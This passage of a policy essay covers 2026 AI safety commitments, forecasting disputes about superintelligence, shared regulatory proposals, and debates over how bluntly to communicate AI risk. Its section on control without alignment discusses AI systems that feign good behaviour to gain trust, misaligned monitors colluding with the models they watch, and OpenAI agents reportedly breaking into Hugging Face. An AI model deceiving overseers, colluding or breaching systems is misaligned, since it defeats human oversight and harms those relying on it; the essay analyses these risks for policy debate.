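The third row of the table matters because real developers watch one another. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. One developer breaking its safety promises could therefore lead others to break theirs.

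Good behaviour can spread too, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. But the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, and Amodei concedes that leading also speeds the field up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals also copy the race to superintelligence, and that the safety practices they copy are badly inadequate.

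### What companies agreed to in autumn 2026

In July 2026, a total of 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down jointly. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

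Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether it followed its own rules. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he noted that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

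On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. Each also promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members oversee the whole process. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

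The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies accepted the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards in place. The promise about the board committee is weaker, since companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

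These are mundane responses that could become useful. An auditor who knows what a company is doing is a first step towards verification. But the companies hire their own auditors, and the published commitments don't require anyone to stop training a dangerous model or to build the next one more slowly. The accord might move developers a little towards the table's last row, but it doesn't include the agreement to stop that the inspectors would enforce.

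On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay, which Amodei said would continue if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making future models more capable.

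The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modeled these promises. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is probably this small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because every wait interrupts the process by which each AI helps build the next. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

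Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of what Anthropic is giving up commercially, but it is little help in judging how much the delay improves safety. Olle Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading the details, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

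Outsiders also can't check the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the company to resume. The post's writer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of over a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts as that.

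Amodei's November essay also outlined a law that would come closer to the agreement in the ten-developer example, because it would bind every leading company. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimated that if the requirement took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in response to Amodei's September essay that "we need to pace the frontier", but his statement did not commit OpenAI to any action.

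WPXI reported that Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This only works if someone can tell when a model has reached such a level. If the measure is poor, a company's models could become more dangerous while staying under the limit, and honest inspectors would still report full compliance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI at all.

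| Measure | What it commits anyone to do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord and its deadlines | Six companies create internal controls, hire auditors and set up board oversight, voluntarily | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic starts pretraining one model at least six weeks late | Mostly Anthropic itself |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps each new leading model out of capabilities research for two weeks, as an experiment | Mostly Anthropic itself |
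| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 day wait | Nothing unless it becomes law, when it would bind every leading company | Outside evaluators, under the same proposal |
| Amodei's proposed capability thresholds | Nothing unless they become law | Government agencies or testers they license, if they can measure capability well enough |

Every company in the table is American, which limits what even perfect compliance could achieve. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei also supports coordination with China, but considers a pause neither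 feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Semafor's *View* describes the group's own plan for such a deal as "a bit like a fairy tale." The plan calls for a temporary pause by both countries, with elaborate checks against cheating. Yudkowsky's critics could say the same of a pivotal act.

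## Policies that people with opposed forecasts can both accept

A pivotal act and a deal with China both respond to the prospect of an AI that nobody can control. Many people who work on AI policy doubt that this will happen and are unlikely to change their minds soon, but they can support the same laws as people who expect it, for different reasons.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). In one of his examples, three people want to protect endangered species for different reasons. One feels a duty to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law without settling whose reason is right.

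Sunstein was most interested in people who agree on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it, as judges on the same court must when their philosophies differ. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion.

Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about machines taking over can both support a rule that developers must report certain incidents. Such a rule is more useful than agreement on a principle like "responsible" AI, which hardly anyone opposes. Sunstein notes that legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", which left other people to work out what that meant. But even with a specific rule, people who never agreed on its purpose may disagree about how to apply it.

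### Two forecasts

In April 2025 two groups published opposite forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Two weeks later the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity.

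Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy. They think this will take decades, because inventing a technology is much faster than learning to use it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks will likewise come mostly from its use, so institutions will have many chances to intervene.

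*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, predicted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, would begin within two to ten years and lead to systems far beyond human ability. It also argued that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. AI companies are bold users, and few rules stop them from using their own models for research.

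The two groups even disagree about the present. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Much of the doctors' other use of AI was for chores such as transcribing notes.

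Compromise between these views is hard. Nonproliferation policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such policies might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor count that concentration among the main dangers of a normal technology. Encouraging open models would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

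The AI Futures Project replied that it favors rules for the big companies and treaties between countries, not a ban on open models that leaves those companies alone. It thinks the rules and treaties would reduce both dangers. If so, the conflict is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, though they would still object to giving governments so much control.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

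Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster that nobody intended, a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. They argue that a 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

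Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk from misalignment might be zero, because a system that badly misreads instructions should fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but less so for a system that behaves well in minor jobs in order to get an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, consider such deception an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

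They don't think anyone can put a useful probability on AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases or known rules to work from. They also think governments should avoid restricting people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, favours resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. It gives the example of internet worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, and did not restrict access to computers. Against AI-assisted biological attacks, the paper proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA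 and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

In the same essay, they call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures are sometimes justified. But AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, because its basic techniques are widely known, while enriched uranium is hard to get. They estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping powerful AI scarce would require increasingly harsh controls.

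The first of the AI Futures Project's two main objections to the idea of speculative risk is that speculative risks can't be clearly separated from other risks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, so forecasters were not working from an established probability. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put either kind of risk at 0% or 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that.

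The second objection is that waiting for certainty can be disastrous. In early March 2020, some people saw COVID-19 spreading quickly in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought this forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well in other countries. The AI Futures Project recognises that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It asks only that people who are very unsure not act as if they were sure they were safe.

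Both positions are partly right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous by nature, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is 5%, the same as for a familiar hazard with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The AI risk deserves as much concern as the familiar one, even though it is more speculative. The uncertainty is also a reason to investigate, because research that settled the question would have a 90% chance of showing that society doesn't need the precautions.

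Waiting for decisive evidence only works if it arrives before the catastrophe. Astronomers had seven years to track the asteroid 2024 YR4. With AI, the decisive evidence might be the disaster itself, in which case some precautions have to come before it. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research, early warning systems and a readiness to change course. The dispute is about how much to spend, and how much freedom to give up, before the evidence arrives.

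### What both groups endorsed

The two groups have a lot in common. Three of the authors attended a workshop in July 2025 where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, Narayanan, Kapoor, three of the AI 2027 authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The AI Futures Project had already described the other side as "maybe 75% allies".

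Each measure in the table makes sense under both forecasts, though often for different reasons.

| Measure both groups endorse | Why it helps if AI is a normal technology | Why it helps if superintelligence may be near |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors test systems during and after training | Regulators learn which harms are real | Outsiders may notice dangerous abilities early |
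| Whistleblowers get stronger protection | Staff can report ordinary misconduct | Staff may be the only people who know how fast AI is improving |
| Governments build technical expertise | Officials can help others defend against AI-assisted attacks | Officials can recognise an emergency |
| AI systems don't control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions | Current systems make unpredictable mistakes | A misaligned system could use that power against people |
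| Governments watch for rapid AI progress in secret | Openness about AI is useful anyway | Oversight has to start before AI becomes too capable to oversee |

Some of these policies are still closer to principles than to rules. For instance, both groups want independent auditors, but they didn't settle who would pay them, what they could publish, or what would happen to a system that failed an audit.

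In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. One of Anthropic's founders said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. People who fear a race might accept that reason, while people who want public evidence were understandably frustrated. A general promise of transparency doesn't settle whether such evidence should be published. Giving a regulator the full report might satisfy both groups, but METR had access only because Anthropic allowed it.

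### Does control work without alignment?

In the joint article, both groups say that nobody has solved alignment and that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also want controls that work even if alignment fails, such as monitoring a system and limiting what it can access. They disagree about whether these controls would work on AI that is more capable than people.

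Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They start from misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so the better defences are email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. They expect the same layers of protection to work against a misaligned AI. Defenders could also examine the AI's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

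The AI Futures Project considers control valuable while AI is near human level, mainly because it gives researchers time to solve alignment. It compares controlling more capable AI to counterespionage. A good password keeps out an ordinary thief, but an agency facing a hostile intelligence service also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. Similarly, AI monitors are little help if they are misaligned too, since they might cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch.

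This is a strong objection because it concerns whether defenders can trust their own tools. Monitors that use a model's internals, like the observer described earlier, might justify that trust, but nobody has yet shown that their reports would be truthful about things people can't check.

Recent events also make "not particularly hard" look too confident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so the break-in shows that a leading company can fail at control well before the stage at which *AI 2027* predicts control will stop working. Better security might have stopped them, so the break-in doesn't prove that control is hopeless.

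### A shared forecast that failed

In the joint article, all the authors also forecast that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science". The AI 2027 team agreed with this part "only barely".

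The forecast about science failed within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow 88 hours after the company launched the first ones. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

OpenAI's staff gave the agents some direction by choosing the problem, telling different groups which version to attempt, and passing useful ideas between groups. They gave much less direction for the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Solutions took an average of three hours' worth of computing.

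The joint forecast made no exception for mathematics, even though Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that experiments on people and organisations would limit how fast AI could learn. This weakens the defence that mathematics isn't science because it needs no laboratory. "Independently" is also a fair description of a model that solves an open problem from one prompt.

The three AI 2027 contributors who signed the joint article have since moved away from the rest of the shared forecast too. In November 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. The term describes roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human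 researchers without AI. The forecast changed because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI.

Narayanan has moved much less. In a July 2026 talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He still expected AI to transform the world over decades when he spoke to Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

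This is consistent with what he and Kapoor wrote in 2025, that even rapid gains in ability would take a long time to change society. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence against their main claim. It is also unclear how far the new abilities extend. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* then raised the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

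METR's finding is a bigger problem for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Research that runs twice as fast is what the early part of a runaway loop would look like, though it is not yet one.

### What happens to the shared policies?

None of the shared policies depended on AI being bad at mathematics, so the failed forecast doesn't undermine them. The case for watching for secret progress is now stronger. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model it described as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. The public knows about these models because the companies chose to disclose them.

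The groups may now have less time. If the world of early 2029 was going to look much like that of 2025, governments could adopt the shared measures first and argue about superintelligence later. That is harder if AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Governments have also been slow to act. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that there had been no concrete US federal action even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing. The accord of September 2026 brought promises of outside audits, but only voluntary ones.

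The shared measures are probably not strong enough for the worst case, because most of them reveal danger without stopping it. If an auditor found that a company's AI was rapidly improving itself and that nobody could reliably control it, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer to strengthen society's defences, while the AI Futures Project would want to stop the research. The joint article doesn't commit either group to the other's response. The AI Futures Project evidently wants more than the shared list, since Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, mention publishing a longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and proposals for regulating AI within the US.

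Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments can't manage the easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones. This is a good reason to start with the policies both sides accept, especially as a treaty would need inspectors and officials who understand AI, but it doesn't show that governments should stop there.

Both groups oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of data centres or technology companies, which could be a much stronger commitment than it looks. Read strictly, it might forbid a company to let AI run its research with little human supervision, which is how AI 2027 expects the danger to arise. But a loose reading would allow almost anything as long as a person remained nominally in charge. The groups could agree on the wording because they didn't have to choose between these readings.

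A conditional rule might get further. Suppose a law required a company to pause if auditors found that its AI had passed some threshold of self-improvement, and a pause would cost $100 billion. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of this happening expects the law to cost $2 billion. Someone who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $60 billion, but also expects it to prevent something far worse. They could both accept the law because they disagree about the future. Such a rule would need ways to tell which future is coming, and the two groups have been working on those together.

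The sceptic would still worry about false alarms, and might reject any rule that let officials halt research on weak evidence. METR's report shows how soon that argument could start. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, while a sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". Outsiders had no good way to decide between them because the key evidence was redacted.

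## Credibility: ration unusual claims or state them plainly?

Few legislators or voters have time to work through the arguments about AI takeover, so they judge them partly by whether the speaker seems sensible. They are in a similar position to outsiders who must decide how far to trust the people who saw evidence a company has redacted. Someone who wants to warn them can ration strange claims to stay credible, or can state those claims plainly and hope that candour gains more trust than it loses.

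### Weirdness points

In 2014 Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, published a widely discussed argument for rationing unusual claims. His readers were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and who hold many opinions that others find odd. He told them they had only a few "weirdness points" to spend before people stopped listening. Someone who urges friends to give away half their income, go vegan, sign up for cryonic freezing and support open borders will probably meet resistance on all of it, but might do much better by pushing just one.

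Wildeford reasoned that people tend to reject an absurd-sounding idea even when the evidence for it is good, especially if few others believe it. He also thought that one odd trait affects how people judge everything else about a person, so he recommended dressing conventionally. He suggested promoting ordinary policies that are almost as good as the radical ones, such as a better tax credit for low earners instead of a universal basic income.

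He acknowledged that he had little evidence and was sceptical of it. He called the benefit of picking one idea a hypothesis, and asked for market research on which beliefs people find strange. One of his tips, to make a huge request first so that the real one looks small, conflicts with the others because it means opening with the strangest thing on the list.

Most of this advice is compatible with being blunt about AI. Someone can wear a suit, avoid mentioning veganism, and still talk openly about machine takeover. Wildeford even wondered whether effective altruists should leave AI risk to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The advice conflicts with bluntness when it favors ordinary policies that are "almost as good" as unusual ones. A tax credit might achieve most of what a basic income would. But how close an annual safety report comes to achieving what a ban on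 superintelligence would depends on how likely a takeover is, which people already disagree about.

### Credit that people earn

A reader told Wildeford that social psychologists already called this idea "idiosyncrasy credit". *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) set out a theory of how groups treat members who break their norms. Each member has a balance of credit, made up of the others' good impressions. Hollander defined its size as how far the member can deviate before the group punishes them. Competence at the group's work adds to the balance, and likeability or status elsewhere can too. Odd behaviour reduces it, and if it reaches zero, the others no longer see the person as a member.

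Hollander wanted to explain why leaders seem to uphold a group's norms and yet are the ones who change them. He proposed that leaders do the two at different times. Newcomers build up credit with the group by conforming and proving competent, and the group later lets them depart from its norms.

The allowance for unusual claims isn't fixed. One of Wildeford's readers said that Yudkowsky had increased his by writing a very popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, though another replied that this had reduced it with anyone who finds fantasy weird. The first reader had also found that being efficient and helpful at work let him be odder there, but not elsewhere. Claims can also become less strange over time. It was strange to tell a legislator in 2014 that an AI might break out of its test environment, but in 2026 it was in the news.

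An odd claim doesn't always reduce the speaker's credit either. Hollander thought that a high-status member loses less than a marginal one for the same behaviour, and that a group which wants new ideas from its leader may lose respect for one who takes a "passive and ostensibly safe course". That could easily apply to experts on AI risk. A legislator who asks an expert about the worst case and hears only about spam might doubt the expert's usefulness.

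But Hollander argued that leaders have less freedom to break the expectations of their own role. People expect scientists to be careful with evidence, so an eminent scientist's credibility would probably suffer less from an alarming conclusion than from a sloppy argument for it.

Wildeford also assumed that sounding odd on one topic makes a speaker less credible on others. Hollander's theory partly supports this. In it, a person has a single balance within each group, which Hollander admitted was only an approximation, but a separate balance in every group. Legislators and machine-learning researchers can therefore judge the same speaker very differently. These audiences are now hard to keep apart, because a frank remark on a podcast for researchers can reach a senator's staff the same day. An advocate probably benefits from keeping quiet about cryonics, but telling legislators a milder story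 about AI than colleagues hear is riskier, because the legislators may well find out.

All of this is theory. Hollander believed it applied to whole societies as well as small groups, but his 1958 paper reports no new experiment and does not address testimony about superintelligence.

### Sounding normal without changing the subject

Perhaps advocates could describe the unusual danger without making it sound unusual. In a later online debate, one effective altruist suggested starting with an everyday failure, in which an AI does what someone asked but in a bad way that nobody intended. The speaker could then bring up the AI that turns everything into paperclips, or perhaps leave it out, since the same safeguards would prevent both.

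A critic said this was untrue, because people who accept only the milder problem can solve it with milder remedies. If a recommendation system misbehaves, the company can switch to showing posts in date order or go back to simple rule-based software. Neither does much about the kind of AI that could cause extinction, so the milder story can win people over and still leave them supporting policies that don't address that risk.

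Vague wording has the same fault. The statement that an AI system might be hard to control, and that some experts think this could be really dangerous, sounds reasonable, but it also describes a chess-playing robot that mistakes a child's finger for a piece and breaks it. The critic had noticed that jargon makes AI risk sound less weird, and suspected this was because listeners give it a tamer meaning. If they hear that a "goal-directed system" may cause a "catastrophic outcome", they may think of software that copies human prejudices, a mistake nobody makes on hearing that an AI may deliberately kill everyone.

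Another participant defended the gentler sentence as a first step that someone else could build on later. She imagined a student who goes to only one talk and later makes strategy decisions at Google DeepMind. If the student remembers only that AI might kill everyone, they may assume the speaker expected a war with walking robots and ignore the subject when it comes up at work. If they remember instead that advanced AI might be hard to control, they have less information but fewer reasons to dismiss the next person who raises the subject.

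That is a good argument for explaining things in order, as long as the speaker doesn't pretend the first step is the whole worry. It also takes skill. The critic guessed that about 50 people in the world could make the case for AI risk sound less weird without changing its content, and lowered the guess to about 30 after asking some people to try.

Measure is unceasing's *A basic argument for AI risk* (2022) quotes a related test by Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. Shah asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't think was clearly flawed, and two succeeded. One argued that the risk was non-trivially likely, and the other that it was speculative but worth investigating. Shah alone judged the arguments, and he judged whether they were sound, not whether they sounded normal. Still, the result is a problem for both sides, because advocates who can't make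 a sound case in their own words will do worse if they have to disguise it, and stating it more forcefully won't fix it.

### MIRI's case for bluntness

People advised MIRI to stay inside the Overton window and hoard its credibility. In its 2024 communications strategy it declined, saying that it wanted to "shatter" the window. Its objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it gives three reasons for saying so:

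1. Many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private and say something weaker in public, so hardly anyone is being candid.
2. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
3. The request is enormous, and only the full reason for it will move anyone to act. Policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is that everyone dies, including their children.

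MIRI accepts that, in the short term, people may discount it or stop inviting it. In return, it hopes to keep a reputation for having a clear agenda and being honest about it.

The first reason justifies bluntness from some groups but not from all, because it relies on others to keep building coalitions. The second is a claim about audiences, and MIRI gives no data for it. If MIRI is right about the danger, the third is persuasive, because a legislator who thinks the problem is biased hiring software has no reason to shut down an industry.

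MIRI also makes the smaller request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and technical controls they would need to halt AI development if they later decided to. This doesn't seem evasive, because MIRI says openly what the switch is for. A speaker can reasonably combine a modest request with an extreme claim if they explain how one leads to the other.

Yudkowsky had already been this candid in a TIME article in March 2023. He refused to sign that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

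The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article, and people in the room laughed. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Advocates of rationing unusual claims can cite the laughter and advocates of stating them plainly can cite the signatures, but nobody knows how much the article contributed to the statement or its reception. The article also combined a claim about extinction with a proposal for airstrikes, so the laughter doesn't show which of them people found ridiculous. A separate worry is whether such language could encourage violence.

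### Soares asks everyone to be braver

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wants others, especially people who work in policy, to speak plainly too. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

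Soares thinks that if people mention extinction as though they were ashamed of it, listeners will treat it as shameful. By "courage" he means the content of what someone says, not a confident or arrogant manner. In a discussion of the essay, he compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff. He said a passenger who believes the car is about to go over should shout "stop", not suggest a conversation about "gravity risks".

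The dinner is a good anecdote, but Soares chose it, and he can't share the details of most such conversations. He mentions that some people dismiss remarks like the official's as politicians telling supporters what they want to hear. Even if the official meant what he said, he already agreed with the idea. The story shows that the other guests misjudged him, but someone who had never considered the idea might have reacted differently.

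A critic in the same discussion agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought they should also make clear which ones aren't obvious. Otherwise listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots, and will be less comfortable asking why anyone would believe such a thing. The critic had learned this from giving a talk in which he meant to invite objections but came across as thinking his strange beliefs were obvious.

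Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He complained that people get lost in disputes about whether the chance of disaster is 25% or over 90%, and then sound unsure whether there is a problem at all. He argued that the current race is reckless at either number.

But people at 25% may have an honest reason not to shout "stop". One of them said he could imagine many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse. He compared it to the Iranian leftists who said confidently that the Shah's regime had to end, and were right about the regime but not about what would follow. If he stated his view plainly, he would say that the danger is serious and that he doesn't know whether a ban would help. MIRI might find that watered down, but it would be his full view.

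### Why did SB 1047 fail?

Soares's main example of timid communication is SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It applied only to the most expensive AI models and would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The legislature passed a weakened version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

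Soares's essay for MIRI unfairly describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand regulation strong enough to prevent it. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that this advice was dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a slightly weaker one might have become law.

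Soares concluded the opposite. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set the United States back in its race with China, and that J. D. Vance said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares took this to mean that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to the risk of extinction, and saw it as an attempt to regulate a normal young industry. He could see why, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and this mismatch made the bill look "fishy".

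Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on a California bill, so their remarks are weak evidence about why this one failed. Newsom's stated reasons don't fit either explanation well. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could miss smaller dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security. Neither weakening the bill a little more nor adding a paragraph about extinction would have answered that objection. He may also have had reasons he didn't state, and AI companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill.

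In the discussion of the essay, the critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies and investors surely wouldn't have. Soares had no strong view on whether a blunter bill would have passed. He recalled thinking that his advice would make the bill less likely to pass but help the public conversation more, though he warned that this might be hindsight. He thought the actual bill had damaged that conversation by implying that nobody who mentioned extinction could be taken seriously, and that annual reports would more or less deal with the problem.

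The two friends were partly judging success by different outcomes. The drafter wanted a law, while Soares cared more about what people would believe after the argument.

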